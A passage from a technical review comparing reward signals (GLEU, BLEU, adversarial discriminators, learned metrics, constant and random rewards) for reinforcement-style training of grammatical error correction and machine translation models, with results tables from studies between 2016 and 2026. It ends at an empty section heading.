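The discriminator probably received more tuning than GLEU. Raheja and Alikaniotis compared scores on development data to choose the discriminator's starting accuracy and the share of updates that used a reward. They tested different shares on a Transformer trained with the CNN discriminator. They also tried generator learning rates between 0.001 and 0.2. The paper describes no separate search for GLEU. They later wrote on the website of Grammarly, where both worked, that a significant part of their effort went into making the adversarial framework perform well.

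Settings that suit a discriminator may not suit GLEU, because the two rewards differ in scale. In the 20-word example, leaving the error in place lowers GLEU by 0.29. If a discriminator's score $D$ drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ falls by 0.85. The generator's optimiser, Adam, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, but this would cancel the difference only if every update came from the reward. About 60% of the updates Adam handled were likelihood updates, and a reward with smaller differences has less influence relative to these. GLEU might therefore have needed a larger share of reward updates. Raheja and Alikaniotis may have checked this without reporting it.

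The comparison is reasonable evidence that using a sentence-pair discriminator as the reward gives a higher F0.5 than using GLEU when training uses one sample per sentence. Nobody rated the corrections, so it is weak evidence that people would prefer those from the discriminator-trained model.

### Stronger generators

Both studies used generators that started from random parameters and learned only from pairs of sentences and their corrections. Researchers soon began to build correctors on pretrained language models, which have already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. The best discriminator-trained Transformer scored 47.10 on CoNLL-14. A year later, *Grammatical Error Correction as GAN-like Sequence Labeling* (Parnow, Li and Zhao, 2021) started from pretrained correctors that scored between 63.0 and 65.3. A gain of one or two points on the weaker generator may not carry over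 to pretrained correctors.

Parnow and colleagues cited the adversarial system but used the idea differently, and they did not repeat its comparison with GLEU. Their corrector labels each word with an edit, such as "keep", "delete" or "replace", and may go over a sentence several times. In later rounds, the sentences contain fewer errors than the ones it was trained on. To prepare it for them, they sampled edits from the corrector's own probabilities, which produced sentences with new, plausible errors, and paired these with the human corrections. They then trained the corrector on the enlarged data with likelihood training, so the method uses no reward.

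The method raised F0.5 on CoNLL-14 from 63.0 to 63.6 for a corrector built on BERT, a pretrained language model. Training the original corrector for a similar number of extra steps left its score at 63.0, so the gain did not come from longer training. Without pretraining, the same method raised the score from 54.2 to 55.7. Parnow and colleagues attributed the smaller gain with BERT to pretraining having already reduced the mismatch between training and use. Some benefits of elaborate training may therefore shrink as the starting model improves, although their experiment doesn't test whether that holds for rewards.

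### Rewards for large language models

Older correction systems missed too many errors, a failure GLEU was designed to penalise, but large language models often rewrite sentences that need only a small fix or none. On FCGEC, a Chinese test set of errors by native speakers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 18.78 and an F0.5 of 20.77, while older specialised systems had F0.5 scores between 38.23 and 57.22. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported these figures in *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* and designed a fixed reward that discourages needless edits.

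Their reward checks whether the sentence needed a correction and whether the output matches one of the accepted ones:

| Original sentence | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Unchanged | 6 |
| Correct | Changed | −0.1 |
| Faulty | Correct | 2.1 |
| Faulty | Changed but still wrong | 0.1 |
| Faulty | Unchanged | −0.05 |

The final reward for leaving a correct sentence alone is 6 in the paper's text but 4.0 in its formula. Small extra terms reward the right output format. Unlike GLEU, this reward gives almost no partial credit. A generator that fixes two out of three errors gets 0.1, the same as one that replaces a faulty word with nonsense. Like smoothed GLEU, the reward gives a little credit for changing a faulty sentence in the wrong way.

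Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy gradient method now common for large language models. For each sentence they sampled 16 outputs. GRPO compares outputs for the same input, as Sakaguchi and colleagues did in 2017, but it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *CSRP* (2026), another paper on Chinese correction, writes the weight of output $i$ as

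$$\frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation undoes much of the intended effect of the large reward for correct sentences. If the model leaves a correct sentence unchanged in 12 samples and alters it in 4, the unchanged outputs get a weight of +0.58 and the altered ones −1.73. These weights are the same whether the reward is 6 or 4, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the difference between the rewards for unchanged and altered outputs. Li and colleagues reported that 6 gave a higher F0.5 than 4, but under their training method that improvement probably came from chance or from the small formatting terms.

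They tested the model on FCGEC, whose training data they had used, and on NaCGEC, a second Chinese test set that they had not trained the model for. "Reasoning" means that the model writes an analysis before its correction.

| Training | FCGEC precision | FCGEC recall | FCGEC F0.5 | NaCGEC precision | NaCGEC recall | NaCGEC F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, no reasoning | 64.81 | 36.79 | 56.24 | 64.01 | 43.01 | 58.32 |
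| Likelihood, with reasoning | 57.96 | 46.15 | 55.14 | 47.91 | 41.72 | 46.53 |
| Likelihood, then reward, with reasoning | 60.68 | 46.95 | 57.33 | 61.97 | 47.88 | 58.52 |

On NaCGEC, the reward phase added 12 points to the reasoning model. Most of this gain made up for a loss caused by likelihood training on written-out reasoning, which had generalized poorly to the new test set. The full procedure scored 1.09 points higher on FCGEC and 0.20 higher on NaCGEC than the model that corrects sentences directly. The resulting model found more errors but also made more wrong edits. Li and colleagues did not apply the reward to the direct model, so their results don't show how much of the gain required reasoning.

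Taking the most frequent answer out of 16 samples raised the reward-trained model's F0.5 to 58.74 and 59.03. With the same voting, the likelihood-trained reasoning model scored 53.56 and 46.70, no better than with single answers. Even with voting, the reward-trained model scored below the 60.71 that an earlier system, Alirector, had achieved on NaCGEC.

Li and colleagues worked on Chinese partly to avoid the English test sets because, they argued, large language models rewrite those sentences for fluency and the metrics penalise the extra edits. This makes their results easier to interpret but leaves open whether the approach would help with English learner text, which Sakaguchi and colleagues, and Raheja and Alikaniotis, had studied.

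### From fixed rules to learned rewards

Li and Wan (2026), two of the same researchers, later replaced the fixed rules with a learned reward. In *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, they trained a network to rank corrections of the same sentence, both as wholes and token by token, with extra weight on the tokens changed by an edit. With this network as the reward in GRPO, they reported F0.5 scores of 61.29 on FCGEC and 63.08 on NaCGEC, which are 3.96 and 4.56 points higher than those of the rule-based system without voting.

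When Li and Wan generated 16 corrections and let the network choose the best, the scores rose to 65.04 and 64.59. They concluded that learned rewards significantly outperform rule-based ones for this task. A learned reward also beat a fixed one in the 2020 comparison. But unlike a discriminator, which learns whether a human wrote a text, Li and Wan's network learns which of two corrections is better. Their fixed reward was also cruder than GLEU, because it gave a partly corrected sentence only 0.1, no more than a useless change.

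Other recent work differs mainly in how much it relies on human corrections. *CSRP* also focuses on needless edits and bases the reward on how much the edits improve the text. *CEC-Zero* (2025) trains a model to correct Chinese spelling without human labels, using errors introduced into text and a reward that the model generates itself. *VAA-CSEC* (2026) describes this as a consensus reward, which compares the meanings of several candidate corrections and groups similar ones. Such a reward can use unlimited text, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the candidates share.

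For English, *RLDE* (2026) trains editing models on sentences from the BEA-2019 competition without showing them the human corrections. It uses PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model, and its rewards measure linguistic quality without a reference. This avoids GLEU's bias against good corrections that use different words from the reference. However, without references, the quality measures have to detect fluent sentences that no longer mean what the learner wrote.

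*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* describes a reward model, SURE, that addresses this by taking both the source sentence and the correction as input, as a sentence-pair discriminator does. It was trained on 2,400 pairs of corrections for which three large language models chose the same correction as better. The pairs include minimal edits and freer rewrites, so the model can learn that a good correction need not stay close to the original wording. It is also trained to predict whether a correction has fixed each marked error, which makes it harder for fluency alone to earn a high score.

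SURE outperforms GLEU most when at least one of the systems being compared rewrites freely. When one system rewrote freely and the other made traditional edits, SURE matched human preferences in 73.3% of comparisons and GLEU in 52.7%. The figures were 58.1% and 40.9% between two rewriting systems, and 60.4% and 51.6% between two traditional ones. All six figures come from judgements that focused on individual edits. The paper uses SURE only to evaluate existing corrections, so these results don't show how well its scores would match human preferences once a generator was trained to raise them.

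## Which reward worked better in machine translation?

In two translation studies from 2017, generators trained on a discriminator got higher BLEU scores than generators trained on BLEU itself. Human judges in one study also preferred the discriminator-trained generator. Neither study tried GLEU, which in this section always means the translation version. The evidence on GLEU comes from separate experiments, starting with Google's in 2016, in which BLEU rose but human ratings did not.

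### GLEU in Google's 2016 system

Wu and colleagues at Google trained large recurrent networks on 36 million English–French sentence pairs and 5 million English–German ones. Likelihood training for English–French took about six days on 96 graphics processors. They then switched to the GLEU reward with a small likelihood term and kept training until BLEU on development data stopped improving, which took about three more days for English–French.

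The researchers trained eight models per language pair and averaged their scores. The reward phase raised English–French BLEU on the test set from 38.95 to 39.92. English–German BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data. The researchers had used the development data to decide when to stop training, so a gain there somewhat overstates the improvement. During the reward phase, they also turned off dropout, which reduces overfitting by disabling random parts of the network during training. That may have hurt English–German more because it had far less training data, but they didn't test this.

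Part of the English–French gain from reward training could also be achieved by adjusting the beam search, which takes less computation. Plain beam search favours short translations because every extra token lowers a sentence's probability. Google's team corrected for this with two adjustments, one for length and one that penalises leaving source words untranslated. On development data, these raised a likelihood-trained model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU, but a reward-trained model only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reward training therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search and 0.8 with the best settings. GLEU includes recall, so it already penalises omissions, and the reward-trained model gained less from a search that does the same.

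For the human evaluation, the team combined the predictions of eight models into one system, called an ensemble. Raters fluent in both languages saw four translations of each of 500 English sentences side by side and scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| English–French translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Ensemble, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
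| Ensemble, likelihood then GLEU reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the flat ratings. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small. The BLEU gain had shrunk to 0.81 in the ensembles, which may be too little for raters to notice. Finally, BLEU may not match how people judge translation quality.

A rough calculation makes the first two explanations less convincing. The likelihood-trained ensemble scored 0.59 higher than the phrase-based system in ratings and 3.35 higher in BLEU, or about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, the reward phase should have added 0.14 to the ratings. If the two ratings of a sentence typically differed by about one point, the average difference over 500 sentences would have a standard error of 0.045, so an increase of 0.14 should have been visible. The rate is uncertain, though,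 because phrase-based and neural systems make different kinds of mistakes, and BLEU may not penalise them equally.

In error correction, Sakaguchi and colleagues had found that training on the other metric called GLEU raised human ratings, although they used only 200 test sentences. Their likelihood-trained generator was much further from human quality than Google's, which left more room for an improvement that people could see.

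Google's team wrote that their experiments cast doubt on whether the GLEU reward improves real translation quality or only BLEU scores, so they left it out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger datasets. The system's best-known result, about 60% fewer translation errors than Google's phrase-based production system, therefore came from likelihood training alone.

### A discriminator against BLEU

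A year later, Wu, Xia and colleagues compared their sentence-pair discriminator with minimum risk training on BLEU. Their generators were recurrent networks with a single layer, much smaller than Google's. They used 12 million English–French sentence pairs and 153,000 German–English ones. The BLEU scores were:

| Training | English–French | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 29.97 | 23.87 |
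| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 31.3 | 25.84 |
| Discriminator reward | 31.91 | 26.98 |

Training with the discriminator scored 0.61 points higher than training on BLEU for English–French and 1.14 points higher for German–English, and both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Training on BLEU achieved about two thirds of the discriminator's improvement over likelihood training. The size of that improvement is less certain than the differences between the two rewards, because Wu, Xia and colleagues took the likelihood scores from other papers instead of reporting the scores of their own starting models.

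They also reported a higher English–French score of 34.78, which they called the best so far for a network of this kind trained only on paired sentences. That score includes a separate step that replaces words missing from the network's 30,000-word vocabulary. The step added 2.87 points, more than the discriminator did. A likelihood-trained network with the same step had scored 33.08.

The human evaluation covered 500 English sentences. For each sentence, three crowd workers chose the better of two French translations, one from the discriminator-trained generator and one from the BLEU-trained generator. They preferred the discriminator-trained generator in 57.2%, 62.0% and 59.0% of cases, or 59.4% overall. If both generators were equally good, a worker's result would fall within about 4.4 points of 50% in 95% of such tests, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three results.

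The BLEU lead on this language pair was only 0.61 points, smaller than the 0.81 that had made no difference to Google's raters. One possible reason is that the discriminator improved things BLEU does not measure. Another is that picking the better of two translations is a more sensitive test than grading each one. The workers also compared the discriminator only with BLEU-based training, so their choices don't show how much either reward improved on likelihood training.

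A translation could score higher and still be badly wrong. One German sentence meant that we must prevent people from learning about things, especially when they are true. The generator's translation after likelihood training was close to nonsense and had a sentence BLEU of 0. Adversarial training raised the score to 25.45, but the new translation began "we need to prevent people who are able to know about things", which still has the wrong meaning.

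### Mixing a discriminator with BLEU

Yang and colleagues tested BLEU, a discriminator and a mixture of the two in one system. They trained a recurrent network (RNN) and a Transformer on 1.6 million Chinese–English sentence pairs and 4.5 million English–German ones. The Chinese–English scores below are averages over three test sets:

| Reward | RNN: Chinese–English | RNN: English–German | Transformer: Chinese–English | Transformer: English–German |
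|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 33.94 | 21.2 | 41.80 | 27.30 |
| BLEU | 34.52 | 21.75 | 42.14 | 27.49 |
| Discriminator | 35.05 | 22.1 | 42.30 | 27.75 |
| Mixture | 35.77 | 22.89 | 42.61 | 27.92 |

The mixture worked best every time, and its gain over likelihood training was close to the sum of the two separate gains. On Chinese–English, for example, the BLEU reward added 0.58 points to the RNN's score, the discriminator added 1.11, and the mixture added 1.83. This suggests that the generator learned partly different things from the two rewards. But Yang and colleagues chose the mixture's weights on development data (0.7 for the discriminator with the RNN and 0.8 with the Transformer), which gave the mixture an extra chance to score well.

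In the middle two rows, using BLEU as the reward raised BLEU by 0.19 to 0.58 points, while using the discriminator, which does not compute BLEU, raised it by 0.45 to 1.11. This is odd because training on BLEU, if it had worked as intended, should have been the hardest method to beat on BLEU.

The reward formula may explain part of this. With $\lambda$ as the discriminator's weight, each output's reward was

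$$\lambda\,(D - 0.5) + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{BLEU}$$

The reward subtracts a baseline of 0.5 from the discriminator's score but subtracts nothing from BLEU. Suppose the generator samples a poor translation with a $D$ of 0.2 and a BLEU of 0.3. With the discriminator alone ($\lambda = 1$), the reward is −0.3 and the update makes the translation less probable, while with BLEU alone ($\lambda = 0$), the reward is +0.3 and the update makes it more probable. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the reward is $0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times 0.3 = -0.12$. Because BLEU had no baseline, training on it alone could only make sampled sentences more probable, which made the updates noisier.

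Results from another team also suggest that the BLEU reward could have produced a larger gain than Yang and colleagues found. Wu, Tian and colleagues trained a Transformer of the same basic size on the same English–German benchmark and, after tuning the balance between BLEU and likelihood, raised its score from 27.02 to 27.48. Their gain was 0.46, whereas Yang and colleagues gained 0.19 with the BLEU reward and 0.45 with the discriminator. The implementations differ in many details, but the discriminator's advantage over BLEU may have depended on a weak version of BLEU training.

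Yang and colleagues also ran published code for minimum risk training on the RNN. It scored 34.64 on Chinese–English and 21.6 on English–German, close to the scores with their own BLEU reward and well below those with the mixture. The gain on Chinese–English was 0.70 points. Shen and colleagues had reported a gain of six points on their validation data, but their likelihood-trained system had a lower starting score.

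The study measured success only by BLEU, with no human ratings of the translations. BLEU is a reasonably independent check on the generator trained with the discriminator alone, because it wasn't part of that generator's reward. It was part of the mixed reward, however, so some of the additional gain from the mixture may reflect a closer match to the metric. The results also don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the long additional training.

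### BLEU, GLEU or two-word runs?

Training on BLEU doesn't necessarily raise BLEU more than training on another overlap metric. In *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation*, Shao, Feng and Chen (2018) tried three fixed metrics as rewards for a recurrent Chinese–English generator: BLEU, GLEU, and bigram precision, the share of the output's two-word runs that occur in the reference. They tested each with minimum risk training and with REINFORCE. GLEU gave the best results, so they published only its scores. Training on GLEU raised the average BLEU on four test sets from 34.61 to 35.30 with minimum risk training and to 35.16 with REINFORCE.

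This supports the Google team's decision to replace sentence BLEU with GLEU as a reward, though readers can't see how large the advantage was. The gain of 0.69 from minimum risk training is almost the same as the 0.70 that Yang and colleagues got with the published code on similar Chinese–English data.

Shao and colleagues used these results as baselines for a different method, which needs no policy gradient. The generator writes one sentence by greedy decoding. Instead of counting each n-gram in it as 1, the method counts it as the product of the probabilities that the generator gave to its words. Suppose the output is "he goes to school", the reference is "he went to school yesterday", and the generator gave its four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9:

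| Two-word run | Ordinary count | Probabilistic count | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| he goes | 1 | 0.45 | no |
| goes to | 1 | 0.40 | no |
| to school | 1 | 0.72 | yes |

Ordinary bigram precision is 1/3. The probabilistic version is 0.72 divided by 1.57, or 0.46. If the generator lowers the probability of "goes" to 0.3, the two wrong bigrams count for less and the score rises to 0.59. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters, this score has a derivative and ordinary neural training can raise it directly.

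Bigram precision worked best under this method. It reached 36.11, a gain of 1.50 over likelihood training, while the probabilistic versions of GLEU and BLEU reached 35.40 and 35.25. With sampled outputs, bigram precision had done worse than GLEU. The best metric to train on can therefore depend on the training method, even when the final measure is the same.

The probabilistic "GLEU" also differs from Google's in that Shao and colleagues dropped recall and kept only precision. "He went", which scored 0.21 under GLEU against a five-word reference, would get a perfect score on precision alone. The generator evidently did not learn to write very short translations, because BLEU penalises these and its BLEU scores rose. Starting from a likelihood-trained model probably helped prevent this.

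### How much a reward adds to a strong system

Wu, Tian and colleagues tested whether a BLEU reward still helps a strong Transformer trained on plenty of data, averaging at least five runs per setting. Training with the BLEU reward alone raised scores by 0.21 points for English–German, 0.35 for English–Chinese and 0.43 for Chinese–English. Adding a likelihood term brought modest but consistent gains of between 0.46 and 0.75 points.

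Randomly sampling the outputs to score gave better results than generating them with beam search, by 0.16 to 0.28 BLEU points. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of sampled sentences.

They also used a BLEU reward on Chinese sentences that nobody had translated. The generator translated each sentence with beam search, and this translation served as the reference for scoring a randomly sampled one. The reward can't correct mistakes in the beam search translation, but it can make the generator's other outputs more like its best guess. For English sentences without a Chinese source, a second network created one by translating them into Chinese.

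Adding both kinds of text to the likelihood training raised Chinese–English BLEU from 24.29 to 26.13. The BLEU reward then raised it to 26.73, so the additional text improved the score about three times as much as the reward did. The evaluation also used only BLEU, and Google's experience shows that readers may not notice a gain of this size.

### Rewards for language models that translate

Recent systems start from large language models and often use learned quality metrics, which are networks trained on human ratings of translations. Some of these metrics, like a sentence-pair discriminator, need only the source and the output.

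Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, compared BLEU with one of these metrics, COMETKiwi. They trained language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 13,130 Chinese and English examples, using GRPO with eight sampled outputs per sentence. The model had to write its reasoning first and then a translation. It got a fixed penalty for breaking this format and otherwise a reward based on BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two. XCOMET, another learned metric, was not part of any reward. The scores for the larger model were:

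| Reward | English–Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | Chinese–English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

Training on any single metric raised that metric but sometimes sharply lowered the others. Training on COMETKiwi cut English–Chinese BLEU by eight points, while training on BLEU lowered both learned metrics on Chinese–English. Feng and colleagues found that the BLEU reward led to more literal translations, and the COMETKiwi reward to freer ones that kept the meaning.

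The COMETKiwi reward led to higher XCOMET scores than the BLEU reward, by nine points on English–Chinese and four on Chinese–English. But XCOMET and COMETKiwi belong to the same family of metrics and both learn from human ratings, so they may share some errors. Generators can also exploit learned metrics, and a large drop in BLEU is at least a reason to have people read the translations.

Training with the mixture of the two rewards gave higher BLEU scores than training with BLEU alone, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. The gains ranged from 0.42 to 2.57 points across both model sizes and both translation directions. Neither team tested why. One plausible reason is that sentence BLEU often gives similar translations different scores because of incidental differences in wording. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, so when eight translations have almost the same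 BLEU, these incidental differences get as much weight as real ones. A second metric that measures meaning would offset some of this noise.

The choice of reward also affected how well the models translated between language pairs they had not trained on. On English–Japanese, German–English and German–Chinese, the BLEU-trained model averaged 76.59 on XCOMET, below the 78.54 of an off-the-shelf chat version of the same model. The COMETKiwi-trained model averaged 82.43 and the mixed-reward model 81.96. Using BLEU to train a model to match Chinese and English references apparently did little to improve its translation in general.

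Feng and colleagues then compared reward training with ordinary likelihood training on parallel data. The reward-trained model had higher XCOMET scores, with 76.36 against 74.29 on English–Chinese and 86.17 against 84.80 on Chinese–English. They describe the reward as COMETKiwi alone, but the reward-trained model's scores are identical to those for the mixed reward in their main results, so it was probably trained with the mixed reward. This could affect how to interpret the comparison, because the mixed reward, unlike COMETKiwi, includes human references.

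Their main results rest entirely on automatic metrics. Human evaluation is expensive, particularly MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which professional translators mark every error and its severity. *PAMT* (2026), another paper on training translation models with rewards, used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to mark the errors instead. On 3,000 translations that people had already annotated, the model and the human annotators agreed 87.5% of the time on whether a translation contained an error. But if both found errors in 80% of translations, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, so the 87.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. *PAMT* treats the automatic annotations as a guide to overall trends, not a replacement for expert judgement.

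#### A mixture of rewards with human evaluation

The translation team at Google returned to reward training and did pay for professional annotators. The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, described translation models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters built on Google's open Gemma 3 models. The team first trained them on translated text and then on five rewards combined:

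- MetricX, a learned metric that predicts the MQM error score, used here without a reference.
- AutoMQM, a language model that marks individual errors.
- chrF, an overlap metric based on runs of characters, with machine-made translations as references.
- A naturalness judge, which penalises phrases that a native speaker would not have written.
- A general reward model for other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

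chrF, a successor to rewards like BLEU and GLEU, is the only fixed formula in the mixture. The naturalness judge comes closest to a discriminator because it looks for text that doesn't sound like a native speaker's, but it is a language model following written instructions rather than a classifier trained on the generator's output. AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark particular phrases, so training can lower the probability of the faulty words without penalising every word in the sentence equally.

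In automatic tests on 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's average MetricX error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09. This was expected, since MetricX was one of the rewards. The model's score on COMET22, a learned metric that was not one of the rewards, also improved, from 83.1 to 84.4.

Professional translators then compared the model with the original Gemma 3 of the same size on ten language pairs. They found that the model made clearly fewer or less serious errors than the original on seven of them. The MQM error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 on English–Marathi and from 5.2 to 4.2 on English–Swahili. The two models scored about the same on the two pairs with German as the target. On Japanese–English, the error score worsened from 11.6 to 13.4. The team traced this to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error had become less frequent.

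Metrics and human judges can still diverge, as they did for English–German, where the MetricX error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19 while the human error score rose from 2.2 to 2.3. The two scores come from different test sets, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the pattern resembles Google's English–French result from ten years earlier.

The human evaluation results on the other pairs are much better than in 2016, but the team compared only the finished models with Gemma 3, so the ratings don't show how much the rewards contributed. The first training phase could account for much of the improvement, especially since its data included translations that MetricX scored highest out of 128 candidates.

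## Do the gains come from the reward or from the training procedure?

Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English Transformer with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84. Because a constant reward carries no information about quality, they suspected that much of the gain came from the training procedure rather than the reward.

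### How a constant reward sharpens a distribution

Suppose the generator gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It computes them from one adjustable score per token, $\theta_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

If the generator samples token $i$ and gets reward $r$, REINFORCE adds $\eta r (1 - p_i)$ to that token's score and subtracts $\eta r p_j$ from the score of every other token $j$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a constant reward of 1 and a step size of 1, which is far larger than in practice, one update has three possible results:

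| Sampled token | Chance | New $p$ of A | New $p$ of B | New $p$ of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| B | 30% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| C | 10% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

With a constant reward, the changes to each token's score cancel on average. But training visits a given context only a few times, so there is little averaging. The most likely result is that A's probability rises to 0.74, and sampling A again would raise it to 0.81. Averaged over the three possible results, the largest probability rises from 0.60 to 0.66, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

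Choshen and colleagues called this sharpening the peakiness effect. They took 10,000 next-token distributions from a trained Transformer and applied one constant-reward update to each, which lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In their full translation experiment, training on BLEU lowered it from 3.45 to 2.82.

In the example, subtracting a baseline of 1 would make every weight zero, so the model would not change. Choshen and colleagues also tried centring the BLEU reward around zero in their translation system, and the system stopped learning. Centring normally speeds up REINFORCE, so they took this as another sign that the gain did not come from the information in the reward.

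### Improbable tokens rarely reached the top

An informative reward does raise the correct token's score on average. If C is correct and earns 2 while A and B earn 1, the expected changes to the scores of A, B and C are −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. However, nine samples out of ten are still A or B, and each of those updates lowers the probability of C. If C had started with a probability of 0.001, the generator would need a thousand samples on average to draw it once.

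Choshen and colleagues simulated this with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation system. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that started out most probable, and 0 for the rest. The correct token became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had barely risen after a million updates. Minimum risk training gave similar results, although it sharpened the distributions less.

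Some features of the simulation, such as a noise-free reward and a high learning rate, made learning easier than in practice, but others made it harder. The rewards of 0, 1 and 2 were not centred, and Choshen and colleagues noted that centring the reward sped up their simulations. Each simulated distribution also had its own parameters, while a real network can apply what it learns in one sentence to another.

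The full translation system behaved much like the simulation, though. Before reward training, it ranked the correct token first in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the others, it ranked the correct token fourth or lower. Training moved some correct tokens from second place to first and had little consistent effect on those ranked lower. Choshen and colleagues concluded that reward training helps mainly when the generator is already nearly right.

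### The reply: rewards matter on new text

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the constant-reward test under more conditions. They trained one German–English generator on the IWSLT14 data, which consists of translated talks, and another on the larger and more general WMT15 data. They then trained both on the talks with rewards, so the talks were new only to the second generator. They also varied the baseline, the scale of the reward and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the sampled outputs are. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds.

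Their results for the generator that was new to the talks are hard to explain by sharpening alone:

| Training on the new text | Rise in probability of the top token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| Own translations, no reward | 99% | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled | 88% | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 95% | 24.53 |
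| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 104% | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on references | 25% | 29.38 |

The constant reward sharpened the distributions most but didn't improve BLEU, which fell during training. The reported 20.35 is the starting model's score, apparently because no later version was better. A learning rate ten times lower prevented the decline but gained only 0.09 points. The constant reward also lowered the average probability of the reference tokens by 0.12, while the BLEU reward raised it by about 0.10.

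Results from greedy decoding are further evidence that sharpening doesn't explain all of the gains. Making the most probable token more probable leaves the greedy output unchanged. But training on the BLEU reward raised the score under greedy decoding from 19.74 to 22.34, so it changed which tokens were most probable.

The form of a reward can noticeably affect the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer rescaled the BLEU scores in each batch to run from −0.5 to 0.5, which kept their order but gave the worse translations negative weights. This alone added 0.88 points. With the plain BLEU reward, sampling at a lower temperature, which makes the outputs less varied, added 1.20 points, while a higher temperature lowered the score by 1.04.

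#### What remains of the criticism

On familiar text, Kiegeland and Kreutzer's evidence is much weaker. The constant reward gained just 0.01 points, but it raised the top token's probability by only 1%, against 25% for the BLEU reward, so this result doesn't show whether sharpening would have helped. The methods that sharpened the distributions more mostly had higher BLEU scores, but that could be because learning from a good reward also makes a generator more certain.

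The gains on familiar text were small with every method, and the largest, from minimum risk training, was 0.56 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggested that a generator can learn little more from a reward when it has already trained on the same sentences and their references, and that this might explain why a constant reward did so well in the earlier study.

The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) also judged that it is hard to improve strong modern systems with reward training, especially systems that already learn from back-translation, in which a second network creates source sentences for untranslated text. Wu, Tian and colleagues gained 0.60 points on such a system, which suggests that reward training can still help a little.

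This part of the criticism matters for the choice between a discriminator and a fixed metric because the adversarial translation and error-correction systems drew their inputs for reward training from the same kind of paired data they used for likelihood training. In that setting, rewards add least and differences in training procedure can most easily determine the result.

### Random rewards in large language models

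GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a constant reward gives every output a weight of zero and doesn't change the model. Researchers who want an uninformative reward for large language models therefore set each output's reward by a coin toss. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

Random rewards have sometimes worked surprisingly well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues (not the translation researchers of that name) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

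Shao and colleagues suspected that the gains came from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Tokens that are already probable can gain more, much as in the peakiness effect.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping made their models' outputs more predictable, but that alone did not improve accuracy. Kiegeland and Kreutzer likewise found that a sharper distribution isn't enough. Chen and colleagues also got gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models. They proposed that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it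 produces fewer wrong answers to be rewarded by chance.

#### Memorised tests and unlucky prompts

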